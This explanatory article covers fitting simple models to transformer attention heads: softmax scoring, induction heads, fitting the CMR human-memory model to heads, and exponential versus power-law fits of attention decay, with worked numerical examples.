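# Fitting simple models to the attention patterns of transformer heads

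## What is being fitted when a simple model is fitted to an attention head?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. Most of its components process each token separately, but attention heads carry information between tokens. For each token, a head determines which earlier tokens to read from and what to copy from them. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test bed, has 144 heads.

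Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work inside, and they want to know what each attention head does. They can trace the computation through the model's learned matrices, but this is slow. They can also measure how much the head attends at each distance, or to each kind of token, average over many cases, and look for a formula with a few parameters that reproduces the averages. The formula may be a decay curve, a short program or a mathematical model of human memory. If it fits well, a few numbers summarize many thousands. How much researchers can learn about the head from those few numbers depends on which of its quantities were fitted.

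### How a head computes its attention

Each token in a transformer has a running vector called its residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token (and, in GPT-2, of its position), and every component reads from it and adds its own result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. A head in a later layer can read what an earlier head added at a token.

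From the residual stream a head computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the token that does the reading, and the key and value belong to a token it might read from. For a reading token at position i and an earlier token at position j, the attention score is

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √n

where n is the number of entries in the query and key. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called the softmax then turns the scores of one query into attention weights:

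w(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 1) + exp s(i, 2) + … + exp s(i, i)]

The sum stops at i because these models cannot attend to later tokens. Scores can be any number, but the weights for one query are fractions that sum to 1. The head then multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and writes the total into the reading token's residual stream.

A head has two separable parts, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit computes scores from queries and keys to determine where the head attends, and the OV circuit turns values into the output the head writes. They illustrate the split with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. If the model contains only attention layers, its output on the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

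A model fitted to attention patterns describes only the QK half of a head. Two heads could attend identically while one raises the probability of the token it attends to and the other lowers it. A large attention weight can also have little effect, because the value vector it multiplies may be tiny. Elhage and colleagues therefore often plot each weight multiplied by the length of its value vector. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which removing heavily attended tokens often made little difference to a model's predictions.

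### Three head types on a repeated sequence

Several kinds of head are easiest to see on repeated text. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) uses the sequence "light, cat, table, water, light, cat, table, water". At the second "cat", in position 6, a previous-token head attends to the word immediately before. A duplicate-token head attends to the first "cat". An induction head attends to "table", the word that followed the first "cat". If the induction head also copies the word it attends to, the model will correctly predict "table" next.

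Distance and lag both describe where these heads attend. Distance is how many tokens back the attended token is. Lag, which is used for repeated sequences, is the attended position minus the position where the current token first appeared (here, position 2).

| Head type | Attends to | Distance | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | light, position 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Duplicate-token | cat, position 2 | 4 | 0 |
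| Induction | table, position 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the repeated passage is instead eight words long, the previous-token head still attends at distance 1. The duplicate-token and induction heads keep their lags of 0 and 1, but their distances grow to 8 and 7. Distance is therefore the natural scale for a head that responds to position, and lag for a head that responds to a match. In ordinary text, repeats come at varying intervals, so plotting an induction head's attention by distance would spread its sharp preference into a low hump.

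Real heads match the definitions only approximately. In GPT-2 Small, the head with the strongest induction pattern (head 1 of layer 5) has average scores that fall gradually with distance from the match and are higher at positive lags than at negative ones. Li and colleagues tried a memory model on this head because people recalling word lists show a similar pattern of gradual decline. On the first pass through the words, when there is nothing to match yet, the head attends mostly to the first token. Researchers call a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning an attention sink.

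### From scores to weights

Adding the same constant to all of one query's scores doesn't change its attention weights, because every exponential in the softmax is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 12, 11 and 10. The weights depend only on differences between scores, which *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem. Some of a model's parameters therefore have no effect. Many transformers add a learned constant vector, or bias, to every key, and *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) points out that this only shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount.

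The overall height of a score curve therefore doesn't affect where the head attends. Anyone fitting scores has to either include a free additive constant or remove the constant beforehand. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, removes it by subtracting the mean from each query's scores, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. In one head of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, Lee found that the centred score averaged about 1.5 for the reading token itself and about 6.1 for the first token in the text. The gap of 4.6 corresponds to roughly a hundredfold difference in weight, which shows how strong a sink can be.

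Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the weights. Doubling 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 moves the weights to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which concentrates them much more on the highest score. A fit that can rescale the scores freely cannot distinguish these two cases.

Because the softmax exponentiates scores, the shape of the score curve also determines the shape of the weight curve. If the score falls linearly with distance d, s = c − m·d, then the weight is proportional to exp(−m·d). This is exponential decay, in which each further token back multiplies the weight by the same factor. If the score falls with the logarithm of distance, s = c − p·log d, then the weight is proportional to d to the power −p, which is a power law. Each doubling of distance divides the weight by the same factor, so the weight falls steeply at short distances and gradually at long ones.

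Transformer designers use both facts deliberately. ALiBi lowers each score in proportion to distance, which makes the weights decay exponentially, as *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) explains. *Recency Biased Causal Attention for Time-series Forecasting* (2025) subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of elapsed time from each score, so the weights decay as a power law. *Power law attention biases for molecular transformers* (2025) does much the same with the distance between atoms.

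In these designs the decay is an envelope, and the scores also depend on what the tokens are. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the unnormalised weight is a positional factor times a content factor. The essay *positional kernels of attention heads* starts from this factorisation to separate the two factors in GPT-2 Small. To get a clean decay curve for a real head, one usually has to average over many different tokens and hope that the effects of content even out.

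Scores and weights are easy to confuse when reading this literature. An exponential curve fitted to the scores does not mean that the weights fall exponentially, because the softmax would exponentiate the curve a second time.

### The choices behind a fit

Anyone who fits a simple model to an attention head chooses how to summarize the head's attention, which family of models to fit and how to measure error. Different choices can lead to quite different conclusions about the same head.

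A single head produces about 20,000 weights on a 200-token prompt, so most researchers summarise them. Li and colleagues put 100 common English words in random order, repeat them once, and average the scores at each lag from −5 to 5, which leaves eleven numbers per head. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with 500 tokens and ten random orderings. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) averages weights by distance on ordinary text. A summary can also ignore position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) groups tokens by type, meaning their entry in the model's vocabulary, and computes the average attention from one type to another, such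 as from "October" to "was", across a large body of text. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses the whole grid of weights as its target instead of a summary.

Choosing between scores and weights matters as much as choosing between lag and distance. The head mixes values using the weights, but each query's weights add up to a fixed total. If a sink takes 90 percent of a query's attention, the other tokens share the remaining tenth, and the curve over them looks low even if the head distinguishes sharply between them. Dangal and Shakya point out that average weights must also fall somewhat with distance, simply because longer contexts spread the same total over more tokens. A sink can also distort a single point on the curve. In their data, GPT-2's average weight is about 0.0017 at distance 95 but 0.0156 at distance 100, where their sampling happened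 to land on the first token, so they left out distance 100.

The families of models vary widely in size. Mistry and colleagues fit an exponential with two parameters, after subtracting a straight line to remove the general preference for recent tokens. Li and colleagues use a memory model with four parameters and compare it with a bell curve that also has four. Hayes and colleagues allow any Python program that a language model can write. Adler and colleagues fit no parameters in the usual sense, but their table has room for a number for every pair of token types, which is 2.5 billion pairs for a vocabulary of 50,000. A larger family will nearly always fit the data more closely, whether or not it resembles anything the head does.

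To measure error, the usual starting point is the residual, the measured value minus the fitted one. Mean squared error is the average of the squared residuals. It depends on the units, so a head with large scores will tend to have large errors. R² removes that dependence:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect fit has an R² of 1, and a flat line at the mean has an R² of 0. Li and colleagues use a normalised error, the squared error divided by the variance of the measured curve, which amounts to 1 − R² if the variance is computed over the lags.

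To compare whole grids of measured and predicted weights, Hayes and colleagues use an overlap measure called intersection over union. They take the smaller and the larger of the two weights at every pair of positions, then divide the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The smaller values sum to 0.7 and the larger to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.54, even though the program places 70 percent of the attention correctly.

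### One fit by hand

Dangal and Shakya's averages for GPT-2 are convenient for a worked example. They average over all the model's heads, so the curve belongs to no single head, but the arithmetic would be the same for one. In thousandths, the average weights at distances 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 are 18.373, 8.863, 5.858, 4.493 and 3.404. The model to fit is an exponential with two parameters, a height a and a decay length τ:

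w(d) = a · exp(−d/τ)

Taking natural logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log w = log a − d/τ, which is easy to fit. The logarithms of the five weights are 2.911, 2.182, 1.768, 1.503 and 1.225, with a mean of 1.918. The distances have a mean of 15 and deviate from it by −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products of each logarithm and its distance's deviation (−20.26), divided by the sum of the squared deviations (250). This gives −0.081 per token, so τ is 1/0.081, or 12.3 tokens. The line passes through the means, so log a is 1.918 + 15 × 0.081, or about 3.133, and a is 22.9 thousandths. The fitted weight falls by almost exactly a third every five tokens.

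| Distance | Measured weight (thousandths) | Fitted weight | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.373 | 15.300 | +3.073 |
| 10 | 8.863 | 10.204 | −1.341 |
| 15 | 5.858 | 6.805 | −0.947 |
| 20 | 4.493 | 4.538 | −0.045 |
| 25 | 3.404 | 3.026 | +0.378 |

The squared residuals sum to 12.28. The squared deviations of the measured weights from their mean sum to 146.16. R² is therefore 1 − 12.28/146.16, or 0.92.

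The residuals from the exponential fit are positive at both ends and negative in between, so the misfit is systematic. The measured curve drops faster than an exponential at first and more slowly afterwards.

The answer also depends on the measure of error. Fitting a line to the logarithms of the weights treats a 10 percent miss as equally bad at every distance. Minimising the squared residuals of the weights instead makes the large weight at distance 5 count most, and the best curve then has a decay length of 9.5 tokens and an R² of 0.96. The decay length, the one parameter a reader would want to interpret, changes by almost a quarter between the two fits, although both use the same data and family of curves.

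Changing the family has a larger effect. A power law also has two parameters, and it gives an exponent of about 1.03 and an R² above 0.99 when fitted to the same five logarithms. At distance 50, beyond the fitted range, Dangal and Shakya measured 1.90 thousandths; the first exponential predicts 0.40 and the power law 1.69. By distance 80 the power law is also too low, predicting 1.04 against a measured 1.51.

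## How is a model of human memory fitted to attention heads?

Li and colleagues fitted attention heads with a curve from the context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), a mathematical model of how people recall lists of words. The curve follows from assumptions about how memories form and how one memory cues the next. The exponential and the power law in the earlier example are general-purpose curves, so they don't explain why attention falls off as it does. If a head has the same curve as CMR, it may be retrieving earlier tokens in a similar way.

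The project began at a hackathon in 2023. In *Relating induction heads in Transformers to temporal context model*, Li plotted the attention scores of GPT-2 Small's heads against lag and noticed that some of the plots looked like results from memory experiments. Li compared the shapes by eye with an older model related to CMR, and the fitting came later.

### Free recall in people

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words one at a time and then recall as many as they can, in any order. After recalling one word, they often recall another from nearby in the list, which psychologists call temporal contiguity. They also move forwards through the list more often than backwards, which is called forward asymmetry.

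Psychologists measure both effects with the conditional response probability (CRP). *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall* plots it as the probability that someone who has just recalled the word at position i will next recall the word at position i + lag, provided that word is still available. Suppose the list is light, cat, table, water, door, and someone recalls cat, table, light and door. The three moves have lags of +1, −2 and +4. A move of +1 was possible twice, from cat to table and from table to water, and the person made it once, so the CRP at lag +1 is 1/2. The move of +1 from light to cat doesn't count because the person had already recalled cat. Lag 0 never counts because it would mean repeating the word just recalled.

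Across many lists and people, the CRP typically peaks at +1 and falls off on both sides, with the forward side higher. This pattern is robust. In one experiment in *Time is of the essence*, the study task was meant to make people organise the items by place, but the most likely move in the order of study was still one step forward. People usually see about one word per second in these experiments, but *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* reviews work in which contiguity persisted despite 16 seconds of distraction between consecutive words.

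Retrieved-context theory offers an explanation. It holds that the mind maintains a gradually changing representation of context, ties each item to the context present when it appeared, and later uses those ties to guide recall, as Gunn and Polyn summarise it in *Bridging CRU and CMR in Free and Serial Recall*. In *PEPPR*, Healey and Wahlheim list half a dozen implementations of the theory and note that in all of them context evolves and recalling an item reinstates its old context. One of these implementations is CMR, which Polyn, Norman and Kahana introduced in 2009.

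### How CMR works

The centre of CMR is a vector t, the temporal context, which acts as a fading record of recent words. With each new word i, the model updates it:

t_i = ρ t_{i−1} + β t_i^IN

The input t_i^IN is the context that the word contributes. β determines how far the context moves towards that input, and ρ shrinks the old context so that t always has length 1.

Li and colleagues explain the model by giving each word i a one-hot vector f_i, with a 1 in the word's own entry and zeros elsewhere, so the vectors of different words are orthogonal. During study, a word's input is its own vector. In that case ρ = √(1 − β²), and a word's share of the context shrinks by a factor of ρ with each word that follows it.

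As the list goes by, CMR stores each word together with the context that preceded it. It does this in two memory matrices, which both start at zero and gain a term for every word:

M^FT (word to context) gains t_{i−1} f_iᵀ

M^TF (context to word) gains f_i t_{i−1}ᵀ

Multiplying M^FT by a word's vector returns the context in which the word appeared. Multiplying M^TF by a context returns a blend of words, weighted by how well each word's stored context matches the one supplied.

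Recall uses both matrices. Suppose the person has just recalled the word from position j. The input to the context is now a mixture of the word and its old context:

t^IN = (1 − γ_FT) f_j + γ_FT t_{j−1}

CMR updates the context with this input to get the current context t_k. It then gives each studied word, at position l, an activation equal to the match between t_k and the context stored with that word:

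a(l) = t_{l−1} · t_k

The activations can serve directly as unnormalised recall probabilities. Alternatively, the model can multiply them by a constant, the inverse temperature, and apply a softmax, as an attention head does. The inverse temperature brings the number of parameters to four.

| Parameter | What it controls |
|---|---|
| β_enc | How fast the context drifts during study, and so how fast activation falls with lag |
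| β_rec | How strongly a recalled word changes the context during recall |
| γ_FT | How much of a recalled word's input is its old context rather than the word itself |
| Inverse temperature | How strongly recall favours the most active word |

The 2009 model also had a table of similarities between word meanings, as *Free recall of semantically related words reveals similarity structure* explains, because people tend to recall related words together. Representing words as one-hot vectors leaves out these similarities. This makes little difference for lists of unrelated words, but it means that the fitted curve describes only the effects of order.

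### A recall worked by hand

For the same five words, with β_enc and β_rec set to 0.7 and γ_FT set to 0, ρ is √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.71. Right after cat, the context contains cat at a weight of 0.70 and light at 0.50, and CMR stores table with this context. Cat's weight has fallen to 0.50 when CMR reaches water and to 0.36 when it reaches door.

Now cat comes up during recall. Because γ_FT is 0, the input is just the word cat, which enters the current context with a weight of 0.7. It adds 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49 to the activation of table, 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.35 to water and 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.25 to door. It adds nothing to light or cat, because the contexts stored with those words date from before cat appeared. CMR's forward asymmetry arises because a studied word becomes part of the contexts of later words only.

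In general, the reinstated word contributes β_rec · β_enc · ρ^(lag−1) at positive lags and nothing at other lags. This contribution declines exponentially as the lag grows, and only β_enc determines how fast.

If γ_FT is 1, the input is the context that preceded "cat" during study. That context resembles its neighbours on both sides equally, so the contribution becomes β_rec · ρ^|lag|, which is symmetric and peaks at lag 0.

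| Word | Lag from cat | γ_FT = 0 | γ_FT = 0.5 | γ_FT = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| table | +1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| water | +2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| door | +3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With β_enc at 0.7, the curve peaks at lag +1 until γ_FT passes about 0.71, and then it peaks at lag 0. The values at forward lags hardly change across the table because β and ρ happen to be almost equal at this setting. For curves like these, nearly all the information about γ_FT comes from lag 0 and the negative lags. Psychologists have no data at lag 0, but attention heads provide it because they can attend to the earlier copy of the current token.

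The table leaves out the context carried over from before cat came up (the ρ t_{k−1} term in the update), whose effect depends on what came before. If cat is the first word recalled after the list ends, this context is mostly door and water. Including it raises the total activations (with γ_FT = 0) to 0.69 for table, 0.63 for water and 0.65 for door, so door, the last word in the list, is almost as active as table, the peak. *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall* uses the same mechanism to explain why people tend to begin recall with the most recent words.

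In a repeated prompt, the words recur in their original order, so the carried-over context contains the words just before cat, including light. CMR stored both cat and table with light in the context, so light now adds to the activation of both. Far into a long list, the total activation approaches ρ^|lag−1|, which is 1.00 at lag +1, 0.71 at lags 0 and +2, and 0.51 at lags −1 and +3. The carried-over context can therefore give the curve a backward side even when γ_FT is 0.

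When both βs are 1 and γ_FT is 0, the context holds only the latest word. "Cat" then activates only "table", and Li and colleagues show that the model recalls the whole list in order. The resulting curve is exactly that of an ideal induction head. With the βs at 0.7, the model mostly recalls in order but sometimes skips words, as people do.

The inverse temperature determines how strongly recall favors items with higher activation. Cat activates table by 0.14 more than it activates water. A softmax makes table 1.15 times as likely to be recalled as water when the inverse temperature is 1, and about four times as likely when it is 10.

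### From a prompt to a CMR distance

To get a comparable curve from a head, Li and colleagues wrote a prompt that imitates a memory experiment. They chose the 100 most common English words that GPT-2 encodes as single tokens with a leading space. They ranked words by frequency using constants in the output layer that raise or lower each token's probability regardless of context. In the hackathon version, the 100 words came from the top 162 tokens. The prompt consists of a marker token, the 100 words in random order (the study phase), and the same words again in the same order (the recall phase), for a total of 201 tokens.

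Random words suit the purpose because memory experiments use them and researchers already define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A random list also has no grammar or familiar phrases, so when the list repeats, the model can predict the words only by looking back at the first pass. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a head may have important functions in ordinary text that such a prompt does not reveal.

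For each word in the second pass, they took the head's scores, before the softmax, at the positions around the word's first appearance. Then they averaged at each lag from −5 to +5:

α(lag) = average over s of score(s + 100, s + lag)

Here s is a word's position in the first pass and s + 100 is its position in the second. The average excludes words too close to either end of the list, so it includes 100 words at lag 0 and 90 at lags of ±5.

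CMR's own curve, q(lag), is the CRP it produces for a given set of parameters. The CMR distance is the error of the best curve the model can offer:

d = min over q of (1/11) Σ (q(lag) − α(lag))² / Var(α)

The sum runs over the eleven lags. Li and colleagues searched a grid of 4,620 combinations, with 20 values of β_enc from 0.05 to 1, 21 values of β_rec from 0 to 1, and 11 values of γ_FT from 0 to 1. They also fitted the inverse temperature, which they sometimes call a scale factor. Computing CMR's curves took 90 hours on a cluster, but the curves are the same for every head. Once they had the curves, they could do all the fitting for any of their models on a laptop in less than an hour.

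The grid has steps of 0.05 for the βs and 0.1 for γ_FT, so smaller differences between individual heads are not meaningful.

The published formula also has no free additive constant, so adding 10 to all of a head's scores would change the distance. In the hackathon report, Li avoided this by first subtracting the largest score in each window. The later definition omits that step, so taken literally, it could give two heads with identical attention different CMR distances.

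### Which heads the model fits

Head 1 of layer 5 in GPT-2 Small was the original example. Li and colleagues gave it a matching score of 0.96 out of 1, meaning that nearly all of its attention follows the ideal induction pattern. Its copying score was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the head raises the probability of the tokens it attends to. Its curve also shows both effects seen in humans, contiguity and forward asymmetry.

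In the hackathon survey, Li found only one weak case of this kind of curve in GPT-2's first five layers. The shape became common from the sixth layer on. Every head that behaved like an induction head had it, but so did some other heads. Head 8 of layer 5, for example, had a matching score near zero and a negative copying score, but its curve looked much like those of its neighbours.

Li and colleagues fitted CMR to heads in twelve models: GPT-2 Small, eight sizes of Pythia (a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters), Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. Heads with high matching scores and positive copying scores tended to have small CMR distances. Among the strongest induction heads across all twelve models, the average distance was between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on how many heads were included, compared with about 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters.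 If the variance in the formula is taken over the lags, CMR accounts for roughly 88 to 95 percent of the variation in these heads' attention curves.

CMR also fits a duplicate-token head, whose scores peak at lag 0. In the worked example, a high γ_FT puts the peak there. A small CMR distance means that a head's attention is organised around an earlier match and declines smoothly on both sides. This can be true of both induction heads and duplicate-token heads, although they do different jobs, so telling them apart requires looking at the fitted parameters or the curve itself.

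CMR fits some heads well even though they score poorly as induction heads. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may carry information about several upcoming tokens at once, which would make some attention to lags +2 and +3 useful. They did not test this idea.

Li and colleagues found CMR-like heads, defined as those with a distance below 0.5, mostly in the intermediate and late layers of GPT-2. Pythia and the three larger models from other families gave similar results. The first version of the paper, from May 2024, put more emphasis on the intermediate layers. In Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters, CMR-like heads were concentrated between 50 and 80 percent of the way through the network, while in larger ones they were more spread out. That version used squared error without dividing by the variance, which favours heads with small scores, so the change of formula may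 explain some of the shift towards later layers.

### How the parameters change during training

The developers of Pythia released copies of each model saved at many points in training, so Li and colleagues could repeat the fits on successive copies. In the heads with the highest matching scores, β_enc and β_rec both rose over the first ten copies they examined, while the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, dropped sharply on the repeated word list. β_rec ended up higher than β_enc. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model, the middle layers developed the largest βs and kept them, and the average inverse temperature of the CMR-like heads there also rose.

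A higher β_enc makes the curve steeper, so the head distinguishes more sharply between the word after the match and the words further on. A higher β_rec gives the current word more influence relative to the words just before it. A higher inverse temperature stretches the whole curve. These changes early in training therefore make the heads depend more on the current word and pick out more precisely the word that followed it earlier, as one would expect when an induction head forms.

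The separate values of β_rec and the inverse temperature are less reliable, because each scales the reinstated word's contribution by a factor that is the same at every lag. The two can be distinguished only through the carried-over context, and eleven averaged scores contain little information about it.

### Comparison with people

In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues reported that earlier fits to human recall gave β values of 0.5 to 0.8, and the best-fitting heads had similar values. The later version added Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, which also had similar values.

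This is a fairly loose match, since two heads with quite different curves would both count as human-like. At a β_enc of 0.5, each further step forward multiplies the reinstated word's contribution by 0.87, so the contribution takes almost five steps to halve. At 0.8, the factor is 0.6 and the contribution halves in less than a step and a half.

Li and colleagues also suggest why heads and people might develop similar recall patterns. They cite *Optimal Policies for Free Recall* (2022), which finds that, under CMR, the way to recall the most words is to start at the beginning of the list and work forwards. In this account, a β somewhat below 1 helps when memory is noisy, because if someone fails to retrieve the next word, the context still holds enough about the surrounding words for recall to continue. Data from 171 participants fit the theory in one respect, in that the best performers had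 sharper curves and a stronger forward bias than the rest when they started from the beginning of the list.

It is less clear why a transformer would need this protection against noisy storage, since it keeps an exact key and value for every earlier token. A tail at lags +2 and +3 could help a head for some other reason, or it could be a by-product of how earlier layers mix information between neighbouring tokens.

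Mistry and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. They fitted exponentials to lag curves and found that training usually shortened the decay to between 2 and 4 lags. In CMR, those decay lengths correspond to a β_enc between about 0.63 and 0.80, well inside the human range. But Mistry and colleagues emphasised that contiguity in people holds over a very wide range of time scales, and they found no sign of such a broad temporal context in transformers. The two findings are compatible because a head and a person can have similar curves over five steps in either direction and still differ at longer scales.

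*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) looked for the mechanism directly. It traced how a long-context model judges the order of events and found a single attention head that retrieves stored information about when something occurred. Interventions on the model implicated this head in its order judgments. This finding is closer to CMR's idea of reinstatement than a matching curve is, though it concerns one head and one kind of task. Indiana University's *Temporal coding in neural populations* describes a project on the broader question of whether retrieval in language models resembles human episodic memory or comes from a narrower mechanism for continuing local sequences.

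### The difference in scale

Heads and people differ most in the size of the effect. In head 1 of layer 5, Li measured a gap of 7.5 between the score at lag 0 and scores at other lags, which the softmax turns into a ratio of about 1,808 to 1. In human recall, the corresponding ratios are between 5 and 10, or gaps of 1.6 to 2.3. Dividing the head's scores by a number between 3 and 5 would bring its gap close to the human range, and Li proposed a temperature parameter to do this. Many of GPT-2's other CMR-like heads, however, had gaps close to the human ones.

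Li and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Developers usually adjust a model's temperature only at its final output, and nobody knows whether other attention layers would benefit from their own temperature. The range of scores may also depend on the text used for training and testing. Finally, people may be less thoroughly optimised than language models for predicting the next word, because they also need memory for navigation and decision-making, which could favour more moderate preferences.

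The CMR distance mostly doesn't reflect this difference, because the fit includes a scale factor and the formula divides by the variance. It compares the shapes of two curves of scores, before the softmax exaggerates the differences between scores. Head 1 of layer 5 puts about 96 percent of its attention on the token after the match, and the gentle decline that makes its scores look human affects only how it divides the other 4 percent.

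## Which curve describes how attention falls off with distance?

In CMR, a recalled word's influence on later words falls exponentially with lag, because the context fades by a fixed factor at each step. Researchers who fit attention without a theory of memory have to choose a family of curves themselves. Some report an exponential, some a power law, and some a decline that levels off.

### The families

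In these formulas, y is a score or a weight and d is a distance or a lag.

| Family | Formula | What the parameters mean |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = c − m·d | m is the loss per token |
| Exponential | y = a · exp(−d/τ) | τ, the decay length, is the distance over which y falls to 37 percent |
| Exponential with a plateau | y = b + a · exp(−d/τ) | b is the level where the decline stops |
| Stretched exponential | y = a · exp(−(d/λ)^β) | λ sets the scale; a β below 1 slows the relative decline as distance grows |
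| Power law | y = a · d^(−p) | each doubling of distance divides y by 2^p |
| Shifted power law | y = a · (1 + d/r)^(−k) | the curve is nearly flat well below r and has exponent k well beyond it |

The local exponent, which is the steepness of the curve at distance d when both axes are logarithmic, helps distinguish these curves. For a power law, it equals p everywhere. For an exponential, it is d/τ, so it doubles when the distance doubles. For a stretched exponential with β below 1, it rises more slowly, and for an exponential with a plateau, it rises and then falls back to zero.

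*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) uses local exponents to study a related quantity, the lasting effect of a prompt on a model's later hidden states. It finds that this effect fades nearly as a power law, with exponents between about 0.57 and 0.70 in the deeper layers of two Pythia models.

### An exponential around a match

Mistry and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They averaged each head's attention scores by lag on repeated random lists and kept the heads whose average score was highest at lag +1, among lags within ten of the match.

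In these curves, scores rise gradually towards the end of the list's first copy, because the tokens there are more recent, and they also rise near the match. To separate the two effects, Mistry and colleagues left out lags between −50 and +50 and fitted a straight line to the rest. They subtracted this line from the whole curve and fitted a·exp(−t/τ), where t is the lag, to what remained at positive lags.

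In GPT-2 Small, the line had an average slope of 0.0029 per token and the exponential had an average τ of 3.1 tokens. Both curves describe scores before the softmax. After the softmax, the line becomes an exponential with a decay length of 1/0.0029, or about 345 tokens, and the exponential becomes a curve that drops steeply and then levels off. If a = τ = 3, for example, a token at lag 1 gets 8.6 times the background weight, a token at lag 3 gets 3.0 times, and a token at lag 12 gets 1.06 times.

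Mistry and colleagues chose the exponential because it is common in models of human memory. They did not report how well it fit or try any other curve, so their result gives the approximate width of the peak but is not evidence for its shape. They did not fit exponentials for models trained on FineWeb, a larger collection of web text, whose curves were more complicated.

The average τ can also be misleading. It was 12.1 in GPT-2 Medium, although most heads in both models had values between 2 and 4, so a few heads with long decays must have raised the average. Some heads may also have passed the selection by luck. A curve of 21 random values would peak at lag +1 one time in 21, or in about 7 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. Before any training, 4 heads passed. In a version trained without positional encoding, the signal that gives GPT-2 each token's position, 6 heads passed, and their average τ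 of 29.1 may reflect little more than noise.

### Average weights in ordinary text

Dangal and Shakya, whose GPT-2 averages were used in the earlier worked example, measured attention at distances of 5 to 95 tokens in Wikipedia text cut to 512 tokens. They describe the result as an exponential decline that levels off at around 40 to 50 tokens, and say the same pattern appears in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two sizes of Llama 3.2. They fitted no formula, so "exponential" describes only how the curves look.

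Their published averages for GPT-2 are enough to test the description. The table gives least-squares fits to the seven averages from distance 5 to distance 35, and each curve's predictions at longer distances. Weights are in thousandths.

| Curve | Fitted parameters | R² from 5 to 35 | At 50 | At 65 | At 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | τ = 10.7 | 0.941 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Exponential with a plateau | τ = 5.7, b = 2.93 | 0.997 | 2.94 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
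| Power law | p = 1.03 | 0.9995 | 1.73 | 1.32 | 1.07 |
| Measured | | | 1.90 | 1.56 | 1.51 |

The power law again fits and predicts best, although it has one fewer parameter than the exponential with a plateau. The plateau curve appears to fit very well within the fitted range, but it levels off too early and at much too high a value.

The power law isn't exact either. At distance 35 it already underestimates attention by 0.16 thousandths, more than three times the spread between Dangal and Shakya's random seeds. The local exponent is 1.05 between distances 5 and 10, 0.98 between 10 and 20, and 0.93 between 35 and 50, but it drops to 0.49 between 50 and 80. GPT-2's average attention therefore falls roughly as 1/d for about 50 tokens and then more slowly.

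Between distances 5 and 50, the same calculation gives average exponents of 0.84 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.67 for OPT-1.3B. In all three models, the average weight rises again between distances 80 and 95, which none of the curve families in the table can reproduce. This may be because tokens at the longest distances are more often among the first few in the text, which act as attention sinks.

The choice of queries can also create a decline in average attention with distance. For example, a head might spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens in texts of up to 512 tokens. If the average at each distance includes every query with a token that far back, the head's average weight at distance 50 is 56 percent of its average at distance 5. The average at distance 50 excludes queries near the start of the text, which give each token more weight because they have fewer tokens to attend to.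 Using the same queries for every distance removes this effect.

In 2025, Kenealy and Mozer fitted a power function to attention averaged over the heads and layers of one of Google's Gemma 3 models, with an R² of 0.933. This agrees with the GPT-2 averages, but the R² alone is weak support for a power law, because the plain exponential in the table has a slightly higher R² and is still wrong by a factor of seven at distance 50.

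### Why a straight line on log-log axes is weak evidence

Taking logarithms turns a power law into a straight line, log y = log a − p·log d. Researchers therefore often plot attention against distance on logarithmic axes, fit a line and report its R². But many other curves also look nearly straight on such a plot, especially over a narrow range of distances.

If an exact exponential is sampled without noise at distances 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, a straight line fitted to it on log-log axes has an R² of 0.95, whatever the decay length. If it is sampled at every whole-number distance from 1 to several thousand, the R² is 0.75.

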